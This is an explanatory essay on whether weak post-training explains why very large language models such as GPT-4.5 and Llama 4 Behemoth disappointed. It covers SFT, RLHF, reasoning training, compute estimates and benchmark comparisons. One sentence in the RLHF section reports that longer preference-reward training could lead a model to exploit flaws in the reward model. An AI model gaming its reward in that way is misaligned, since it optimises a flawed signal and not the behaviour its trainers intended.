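# Underdeveloped post-training as an explanation for disappointing very large language models

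## What is post-training, and what is the claim about very large models?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually by far the largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model. Post-training covers every later stage and turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks.

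In 2024 and 2025, three very large models disappointed many people who had waited for them. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for late 2024 but had removed the promise from its model page by December, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, and never released the model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described in *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) as the company's largest model yet for chat, received mixed reviews. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), then postponed it to June and again to the autumn or later, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Nusca (2025) in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes, that Meta abandoned the model before release.

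One explanation for disappointing very large language models is that the base models were sound, but their post-training was not yet good enough for models of that size. This is more plausible if post-training can change a model a lot.

### One base model, several products

The Chinese company DeepSeek built two very different products on one base model and published the scores of both. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it pretrained that model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million processor-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. A base model like this contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because its training text includes exam papers that list one question after another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning, calls this state "knowledge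 without behavior".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next step. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. SFT uses far less text than pretraining. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used about 800,000 examples for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1*. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining text. SFT mostly teaches the form of an answer, such as how to respond to a request, how to lay out the reasoning and when to stop.

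Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which are easier to recognise than to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open recipe, uses RLHF for open-ended tasks that no program can grade. Guo and colleagues replaced the human rankers with DeepSeek-V3. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could start to exploit flaws in the reward model.

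Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. It is mostly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a known solution or a set of software tests, decides whether an attempt succeeded. For each question Guo and colleagues had the model generate 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, and gave attempt *i* an "advantage" computed from its reward r_i:

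A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1 point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. *What Broke & Why* states that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", so the quality of the base model still matters at this stage.

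Guo and colleagues first applied the procedure to DeepSeek-V3-Base without any SFT. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so for the released R1 they alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. Every model in the table below comes from the same base. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model rates its answer above a reference answer, and SimpleQA measures recall of obscure facts.

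| Model | Post-training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| R1-Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 17.8 |
| R1-Dev2 | Dev1 plus reasoning training | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 28.2 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 24.9 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus RL with verifiable and preference rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 30.1 |
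| V3 | SFT and RL for an ordinary chat model | 39.2 | 86.1 | 70.0 | 24.9 |

V3 and R1 share the same pretraining, but R1 scores twice as high in mathematics and only five points higher on SimpleQA. Nobody who had seen only V3 could have known that its base model would support a score near 80% on AIME. The gap between the two models would probably have been wider if DeepSeek had not already trained V3 on the outputs of an early R1 model, which passed on some of that model's abilities (a technique called distillation).

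Post-training can also make a small model look better than a much larger one. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises, people preferred the answers of models trained with RLHF to those of much larger base models that were only prompted. A released product's performance is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its base model. Knowledge tests are a better guide to the base model than mathematics tests, but post-training affects them too. SimpleQA scores in the table range from 17.8 to 30.3 with the pretraining held fixed.

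### Parameters and compute

"Very large" can refer to a model's active parameters, which it uses for one token, or its total parameters, which the hardware must hold in memory. The two counts differ in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models such as Behemoth and DeepSeek-V3, where each token passes through only some of the network's sub-networks, or "experts". DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters. Meta wrote that Behemoth has 288 billion active and nearly two trillion total parameters.

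A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute from the active count:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training software works backwards to find how each parameter should change. For DeepSeek-V3, the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Behemoth, using Meta's lower bound of 30 trillion training tokens, it gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times as much. Using total parameters instead of active parameters would overstate DeepSeek-V3's figure by a factor of 18.

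The rule works for pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a separate compute estimate, because the model must generate rollouts before it can train on them, and each rollout takes more compute with a larger model.

### Three meanings of "disappointing"

A model is below the scaling trend if it does worse than expected for its training compute. That expectation comes from fairly regular curves that relate compute to the error in next-token prediction, and looser ones that relate it to benchmark scores. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, denied that GPT-4.5 was below trend. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, he said the model matched what the company would project from the added compute. If a base model predicts text worse than its compute warrants, something went wrong in pretraining, and post-training can't explain the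 shortfall. The post-training explanation therefore requires a base model that is on trend for prediction error and a released product that reasons worse than such a base should allow.

A model can also fall short of what people had hoped for. The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That is compatible with Chen's statement, because an on-trend result can disappoint anyone who expected a repeat of the earlier jump. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) observed that by the time GPT-4.5 appeared, the field had turned from larger pretraining runs to reasoning. Readers of the benchmark tables were therefore comparing it with models that had an extra stage of training.

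A very large model may also disappoint because of its price. Understanding AI lists Anthropic's charges in late 2024 as $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a model at five times the price has to be visibly better. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) claim in *Scaling Laws* that Claude 3.5 Opus performed well and failed only on price, and that Anthropic kept it back to generate training data and rewards for Sonnet. Understanding AI doubts this, arguing that Anthropic would have found buyers for a dramatically better model even at a high price. Still, a model may be exactly as good as its compute predicts and be a poor purchase. Better post-training would help justify the price only by making the answers more valuable, since it wouldn't lower the cost of generating each token.

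### Three versions of the claim

The simplest version of the claim is that the disappointing models lacked the reasoning stage of post-training. GPT-4.5 appears to fit this description. OpenAI said at launch that the model "doesn't think before it responds", and the *GPT-4.5 system card* describes SFT and RLHF similar to those used for the earlier GPT-4o, along with some new supervision techniques. The difference between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 suggests how much ability can go unused without a reasoning stage.

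Another version of the claim is that the models did receive reinforcement learning, but with too little compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024 most language models received around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. DeepSeek reported a similar imbalance at first, which later shrank. Post-training took 5,000 processor hours for V3, or 0.2% of the pretraining figure (not counting work on the reasoning model from which it borrowed), and 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together, or 5.5%. Epoch AI infers, from outside OpenAI, that the newer methods were probably not mature enough in early 2025 to apply at GPT-4.5's scale. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI says that it scaled up both pretraining and post-training, but gives no figures.

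In the last version, the problem is the recipe, meaning the full set of choices in post-training: the data, the order of the stages, the algorithm, the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes these as coupled decisions that take a lot of expert engineering. Developers do that engineering on small models, where a failed experiment uses little compute, and then apply the settings to larger ones. This can work. Guo and colleagues tried their method on a model with 30 billion parameters before the full-size run, which succeeded, although DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters may make that step smaller than the total parameter counts suggest. For Behemoth, by contrast, Meta wrote that it had to "completely overhaul" its recipe. If the recipe was at fault, running it with more compute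 would not have been enough.

Other explanations for disappointing very large models are poorer pretraining data, faulty training runs, a flawed architecture, the cost of serving the model, and expectations that were too high. Patel and colleagues describe poorer data as a growing constraint on large models, and Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* mentions "training challenges" with Behemoth.

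### Four predictions

If the base models were sound and post-training held them back, four things should follow.

1. Knowledge scores, and other measures that depend mainly on pretraining, should be on trend while reasoning scores lag. OpenAI treats pretraining and reasoning as two separate axes along which models improve, and a model that had advanced along only one of them should look lopsided. Bad data or a botched pretraining run would more likely pull down both sets of scores. Given how far SimpleQA moved among DeepSeek's checkpoints, a shortfall of a few points in knowledge should not count for much either way.

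2. The same base should improve sharply when its developer post-trains it again, with no further pretraining. Taken alone this is a weak test, because DeepSeek-V3-Base improved sharply too and nobody had called it a failure. The improvement has to be large enough to put the big model clearly ahead of smaller ones that received the same treatment.

3. Larger bases should gain at least as much as small ones from equal reinforcement learning. "Equal" is best taken to mean the same problems and the same number of rollouts; equal compute is a harsher test, since the larger model then gets fewer rollouts. The comparison also needs problems on which neither model starts near the top of the scale, and settings that suit each size, or a bad recipe could pass for a bad base. If small models reliably gained more even then, further post-training would shrink the advantage of size.

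4. Large models that come out after the methods have matured should not disappoint. Epoch AI made a related forecast in September 2025: once OpenAI learned to scale post-training productively, its next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Newer models also have newer data and architectures, so their success would fit the explanation without proving it. A run of failures among them, after ample reasoning training, would be much harder to reconcile with it.

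## What did GPT-4.5 gain from its size, and what did its training leave out?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and published its scores alongside those of its standard chat model, GPT-4o, and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. This makes GPT-4.5 the best documented of the three large models. The scores show fairly clearly what it gained from its size, but less clearly whether its post-training was poor or merely lacked a stage.

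### The training OpenAI described

OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card, a document on training and safety tests released at launch, that GPT-4.5 builds on GPT-4o and "scales pre-training further". The model had no reasoning training. It is less clear how much effort OpenAI put into its other post-training.

OpenAI claimed to have scaled up post-training as well, but in an appendix to the launch announcement it credited the benchmark gains to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", its term for pretraining. Both statements can be true, because post-training compute grows with model size even when the data and number of steps stay the same. If a developer reuses the same SFT examples and the same number of RLHF steps on a model with five times the active parameters, post-training takes about five times the compute, but it can still be a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that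 GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. These are outside estimates that match Epoch AI's general hundredfold ratio for models of that period, so they are weak evidence about this model in particular.

OpenAI developed new "scalable alignment techniques" for GPT-4.5, which train larger models on data derived from smaller ones. It credited them with better steerability, a better grasp of nuance and more natural conversation. Developers usually use data from a large model to train a small one. OpenAI probably reversed this to save money, since generating examples and collecting ratings is far cheaper with a small model. The risk is that the large model learns to imitate a weaker one. OpenAI has not explained how it avoided this, but it may have kept only the best examples or used the data to train a reward model.

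OpenAI invented new methods for post-training GPT-4.5, its largest model, so it did not simply neglect post-training. But the benefits it listed all concern conversation rather than mathematics or code.

Some reasoning ability may have reached GPT-4.5 indirectly. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.5 AI With More ‘Emotional Nuance’*, OpenAI used o1 to produce synthetic training data for the model. OpenAI's own documents mention only unnamed "smaller models". If the press report is right, GPT-4.5, like DeepSeek-V3, learned from a reasoning model. The two score about the same on AIME 2024 (36.7% for GPT-4.5 and 39.2% for V3), although V3 is almost certainly much smaller. The companies may have run the test differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that size alone doesn't help much in competition mathematics.

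Scores in the system card also hint that the model's abilities were still changing late in training. On a set of simple agent tasks, such as installing a language model on a server, the launched GPT-4.5 scored 40%, while a version without the safety mitigations scored 25%. Safety measures should not make a model better at installing software, so some other difference in post-training probably accounts for part of the gap. OpenAI does not explain it, and chance may have played a role.

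### Knowledge, reasoning and code

The table combines figures from OpenAI's announcement and system card with the coding score and prices collected on launch day in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025). PersonQA is OpenAI's test of facts about people. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects, and GPQA has difficult science questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, SWE-Lancer uses paid freelance programming jobs, and Aider's test measures code editing in several programming languages. A dash marks a missing figure.

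| Measure | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct (%) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 47 | 15 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (%) | 37.1 | 61.8 | 44 | 80.3 |
| PersonQA, correct (%) | 78 | 28 | 55 | – |
| MMLU in English (%) | 89.6 | 88.7 | 92.3 | – |
| GPQA (%) | 71.4 | 53.6 | – | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 36.7 | 9.3 | – | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 38.0 | 30.7 | – | 61.0 |
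| SWE-Lancer Diamond (%) | 32.6 | 23.3 | – | 10.8 |
| Aider polyglot (%) | 45 | 23.1 | – | 60.4 |
| Testers' preference over GPT-4o (%) | 56.8–63.2 | – | – | – |
| Price per million input / output tokens | $75 / $150 | $2.50 / $10 | $15 / $60 | – |

Size helped GPT-4.5 most with recalling facts. Its accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA add up to 99.6%, while o1's add up to 91%. If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, as these totals suggest, then o1 declined to answer about 9% of the questions and GPT-4.5 declined almost none. GPT-4.5 made fewer errors because it knew more of the answers, not because it was more cautious.

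GPT-4.5's lead of 24 points over GPT-4o is about twice the spread among DeepSeek's checkpoints, so post-training alone probably did not produce it. The 15% score for o3-mini supports this, because that model had plenty of reasoning training and still got few obscure facts right.

The advantage disappears on questions that a model can answer by reasoning as well as by recall. OpenAI had translators put the MMLU questions into 14 languages, and o1 beat GPT-4.5 in all of them and in English. In Yoruba, where training text is scarce, GPT-4o scored 62%, GPT-4.5 68% and o1 75%.

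On the harder tests, GPT-4.5 closed part of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini without a reasoning stage: about 68% on GPQA, 35% on AIME and 24% on SWE-bench Verified. GPQA depends heavily on scientific knowledge, so size would be expected to help most there. A reasoning model like o3-mini also does far more computation for each answer, so its lead on AIME comes partly from its training and partly from that extra computation.

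This combination of strong knowledge and weaker reasoning is roughly what the post-training explanation predicts, but the coding results fit it less neatly. On SWE-Lancer, GPT-4.5 did three times as well as o3-mini and slightly better than o1, earning $186,125 of a possible $500,800. In many of the jobs, the model had to choose the best of several proposals from human engineers. GPT-4.5 solved 44% of these but only 20% of the jobs that required it to write the code. Judging a proposal may depend more on broad knowledge than on long chains of steps.

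METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, found that an early version of GPT-4.5 performed between GPT-4o and o1. It estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. METR ran these tests quickly, with agent software tuned for o1, so GPT-4.5 may have been at a disadvantage.

Thinking time can't account for GPT-4.5's whole shortfall in code. On Aider's coding test, Willison lists DeepSeek V3 at 48% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60% with its thinking mode switched off. Both beat GPT-4.5, and like GPT-4.5, both answered without a long chain of thought. Reasoning training may improve a model even when it answers directly. V3 had learned from a reasoning model, and Sonnet could itself switch into a thinking mode, where it scored 65%. Alternatively, Anthropic and DeepSeek may have had better post-training data for code. Either explanation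 would place the fault in post-training, but only the first involves the missing reasoning stage.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o less in human preference than in knowledge scores. OpenAI's testers preferred it to GPT-4o in 56.8% to 63.2% of queries, depending on the kind of query. In the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen cited a preference rate of almost 70% for professional work, higher than any figure on OpenAI's own chart.

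### Was there a shortfall to explain?

GPT-4.5 was clearly worse than the reasoning models at mathematics, but it may still have done as well as a model of its size should. Trevor Chow, writing as tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tried to estimate what GPT-4.5 should have scored if only pretraining compute had changed.

Chow started with Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text-only models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so Chow assumed that training methods had barely improved between the first and the last. For each benchmark he fitted a curve relating the score to pretraining compute. He then needed GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI has never published, and estimated it in three ways:

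- from reported size and data: 6 × 280 billion active parameters × 13 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- from reported hardware: 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 days, at 33% of their top speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- from OpenAI's habits: 100 times the 3 × 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3 = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Chow settled on 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten times that is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 did as well as or better than the Llama curves predict for that much compute.

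As a check, Chow also started from GPT-4's actual scores and added the gain that the curves predict for the extra compute. He assumed that better methods made each FLOP four times as productive every year. GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, so the 10-fold increase in compute was effectively 160-fold (10 × 4 × 4). The expected scores were much the same.

A moderate error in the compute estimate would have a limited effect. If scores rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, an error of a factor of two shifts the expected score by only about 30% of that amount. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is less certain. In the system card, OpenAI wrote of improving GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", which may not refer to the amount of compute. When Chen described an order of magnitude, he counted efficiency gains as well as compute. If the tenfold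 figure already includes better methods, Chow's check counts them twice, which makes the expected score for GPT-4.5 too high. Correcting that error would make the model look better.

Relying on a single model family is a bigger problem. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the usual six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-4.5 used about seven times as much compute, and the curves have no data in that range. The curves also reflect Meta's data and methods. If OpenAI normally gets more from the same compute than Meta does, GPT-4.5 could match Meta's curve and still fall short of OpenAI's.

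Chen's statement that the model was on trend is useful evidence because OpenAI based its projections on its own earlier models. He also responded to reports that GPT-4.5's training run had gone badly, telling Kantrowitz that OpenAI routinely stops and restarts large runs. But Chen was promoting a product on its launch day, and OpenAI has not published the projections.

The most serious objection, raised in a reader's comment under Chow's post, is that post-training became more effective from one GPT generation to the next, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks in question. GPT-4.5's published scores come from a post-trained model, so they could fall on the curve whether a mediocre base model had excellent post-training or an excellent base model had mediocre post-training. Only scores for the base models would distinguish these cases, and OpenAI has not released any.

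The best substitute is prediction error on text that the model has not seen, which OpenAI can measure before post-training begins. Lockwood quotes a talk on GPT-4.5's pretraining in which one member of the team said that this error falls predictably with scale, and that lower error goes with greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. The team's favourite test text was OpenAI's internal code, because it had never been on the public internet. A speaker also said that, starting with GPT-4.5, data had become a tighter limit than compute in some areas, so poor or scarce data might explain the disappointing results instead. Lockwood considers the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", mainly because few people cared about it and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped promising that superintelligence would arrive soon. These reactions do not show that the error stopped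 falling.

If Chow and Chen are right, GPT-4.5 got about as much out of its training as earlier chat models did, so badly executed training is unlikely to explain its disappointing performance as a whole. The lack of reasoning training could still be an explanation. Chow's curves describe models that had no such training, so a model can fall exactly on them and still, like DeepSeek-V3, perform far below what its base model would allow.

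### Price, reception and withdrawal

Developers paid 30 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 15 times as much for its output. Willison had the model summarise a long online discussion, which took 154 seconds and cost $2.11. At GPT-4o's prices the same job would have cost about 8 cents.

The price gap with o1 was smaller. GPT-4.5's output cost 2.5 times as much per token, but OpenAI also charges for the long chain of thought o1 writes before its answer, so an o1 answer could easily cost more. GPT-4.5's price also had a precedent. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the research institute Ai2, recalls in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at launch in 2023, or twice that for the version that handled longer texts. By May 2024 buyers could have GPT-4o for about a tenth of the price, and they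 judged GPT-4.5 against that.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had early access, found the improvement real but hard to demonstrate. In notes quoted by Willison, he wrote that "everything is a little bit better" with ten times the pretraining compute. He also recalled that in 2023 he and others had struggled to find prompts on which GPT-4 plainly beat GPT-3.5. If his memory is representative, GPT-4.5 was a normal-sized improvement. Chow, however, remembers GPT-4 as a leap on most benchmarks, and thinks GPT-4.5 disappointed people largely because OpenAI had released so many improved models in between. People were comparing it with the latest GPT-4o rather than the GPT-4 of 2023.

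Karpathy also ran a public poll in which people compared GPT-4.5's and GPT-4o's answers to five prompts without knowing which was which. GPT-4o won on four of the prompts. Five prompts are too few to outweigh OpenAI's tests, but the result is odd given that GPT-4.5's selling points were style and emotional intelligence.

Lambert suspects that OpenAI had already distilled GPT-4.5 into the newest version of GPT-4o, and that the smaller model's speed then let the company try more changes and post-train it better. If so, GPT-4.5 was competing with a model that had some of its strengths and better post-training. The commenter under Chow's post likewise thought that post-training was advancing faster because it is easier to iterate on. However, Lambert had no inside information, and OpenAI has not confirmed the distillation.

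He also guessed at the model's size, supposing 5 to 7 trillion total parameters and about 600 billion active ones, against roughly 200 billion active in GPT-4. With his assumption of twice the data, that makes six times GPT-4's compute, somewhat short of the tenfold increase he started from. Overall, he judged GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time" because OpenAI had built a larger model than the available hardware could serve cheaply.

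OpenAI seemed unsure how to present the model. In the first version of the system card, it wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. As Lambert noticed, OpenAI removed the "frontier" line from the version it linked in the launch announcement. Bob McGrew, who was OpenAI's chief research officer before Chen, said that o1's lead on most problems showed that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*. He expected pretraining to become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. This argument could hold even if nothing had gone wrong with GPT-4.5.

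When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep offering the model to developers. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gave notice on 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after the release, and ended API access on 14 July. It named GPT-4.1 as the replacement. According to Techzine, a company spokesperson claimed that GPT-4.1 performed as well as GPT-4.5 or better in important areas, at a much lower cost. Paying ChatGPT users kept access to GPT-4.5 for another year. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT along with other older models with limited usage, and it removed the model in late June.

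The choice of replacement matters for the post-training explanation because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. If the spokesperson was right, a much cheaper chat model had matched GPT-4.5 on important tasks without any reasoning stage. Newer data and a better training recipe could explain that, as could distillation from GPT-4.5. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*, however, quotes a developer who called GPT-4.5 the company's best model without reasoning and predicted that, with reasoning added, it would easily beat o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI never released such a version.

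## Why did OpenAI give reasoning training to a smaller model instead?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it hinted that the model might later become the basis of a reasoning model, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* (2025). But earlier that month, Fortune (2025) reports, Altman had announced that GPT-4.5 would be the last OpenAI model to rely on the old method of ever larger pretraining. The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 followed in April and August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier whole-numbered GPTs had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

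If OpenAI chose a smaller model simply because reasoning training was quicker to develop on it, GPT-4.5's weakness in mathematics is poor evidence about its base model. But if OpenAI tried reasoning training on GPT-4.5 and gained little, the base model was probably part of the problem.

### How a cheaper model could win

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that developers had been spending a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training, and that reasoning methods gave them a productive way to narrow the gap. It claims that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By its estimates for GPT-4.5, tripling the $200 million spent on pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the $2 million spent on post-training would add only $4 million.

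Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. GPT-4.5's total cost of $202 million would then fall to $22 million, with $20 million for pretraining and the same $2 million for post-training, now spent on a more productive kind of training.

The dollar figures are only illustrative. In a footnote, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less, so $200 million may be too low. The ratio would stay the same if both parts of the cost grew by the same factor. The figures also cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even if it cost less to train.

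The tenfold figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores within a family of models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. On GPQA, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models on science and mathematics tests, their estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with 10 as a central value.

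The factor varies a lot between tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget, it was four times as high on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. They improved little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. A small reasoning model could therefore replace GPT-4.5 much more easily for mathematics than for writing or for recalling obscure facts, which o3-mini did badly. But o1 and o3-mini both beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open-ended questions.

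Ho and Berg had few models to compare, and none was as large as GPT-4.5. Their result helps explain why a smaller model could catch up, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4.5 would have gained from reasoning training.

### Why not train GPT-4.5 to reason?

If the factor of ten also held for GPT-4.5's base model, reasoning training would make it perform like an ordinary chat model with $2 billion of pretraining. OpenAI had already paid for the base. Even if reasoning training cost ten times as much on the larger model, it would add only $20 million to a $200 million project.

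Epoch AI raises this objection itself and answers that finding settings that work is harder than doing the final run. The search takes many experiments, and each one needs more time and compute on a larger model. OpenAI's spending makes this plausible, since the $202 million in the illustration is only about 4% of its estimated research compute budget for 2024.

McGrew, Chen's predecessor at OpenAI, gives a similar account of the time involved in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). While training o1, OpenAI already wanted reasoning models to use tools, such as a web browser, while working through a problem. It still took about six months to get from o1-preview, which lacked this ability, to o3. Developers who pretrain a new base model must also repeat the whole reasoning process. The next big step in pretraining usually has to wait for a new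 data centre, which takes years. While reasoning was improving every few months, a team that moved to a slower model would have given up some of that progress.

OpenAI also had competitors to worry about. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and that some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. It suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt to build GPT-5. After that, another long project with an uncertain result would have been hard to justify.

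Epoch AI's remaining point, that good training tasks were scarce, is easy to believe. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an automated method of collecting coding tasks that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and produced 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of less than 5%. The article also reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites for training agents, often at about $20,000 each. That comes to several million dollars, more than Epoch AI's illustrative budget for post-training GPT-4.5.

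But a shortage of tasks doesn't explain why OpenAI chose a small model. Developers can reuse tasks, and Kourabi and Patel say they do reuse the website copies. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4.5 on the problems it had collected for o3. Scarcity better explains why OpenAI didn't keep training a small model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. A very capable model might also need harder problems, since it learns nothing from questions it always gets right, but GPT-4.5 still got many competition mathematics problems wrong.

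Epoch AI's better explanations are therefore experiment time and competition, though it inferred both from outside OpenAI. Both would apply whether GPT-4.5's base model was excellent or mediocre, because the smaller model offered quicker progress either way. They help explain why GPT-4.5 didn't get reasoning training, but they aren't evidence that the training would have fixed its disappointing performance.

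### The cost of long answers

OpenAI may instead have decided that a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would be too slow and expensive to use. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure how much reasoning models depend on long answers. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with different amounts of thinking. Its scores lay close to a straight line when he plotted them against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote.

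Ord then added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. Its scores were slightly below the line. He treated that gap as the benefit of reasoning training at a fixed answer length, and the rest of the improvement as the benefit of longer answers. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
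|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg had used the same data to estimate a roughly even split between training and longer answers. They credited training with all of the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its thinking mode was off. But even then, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ord counted the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from length. His split assumes a straight-line trend, which can't continue to 0% or 100%. When he used a curve instead, he still found that longer answers accounted for the larger share.

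A more basic problem is that Anthropic may have changed other things between the two models. Ord argues that any improvement to the base model would strengthen his conclusion, because part of the small gain at fixed length would then come from the base model rather than from reasoning training. Peter, a commenter on his later work, replied that public comparisons don't separate the effects of changes to the base model, post-training and test settings. He added that developers can filter a model's long answers and train the next model on the good ones. Training could then provide some of the gain that appears to come from longer answers.

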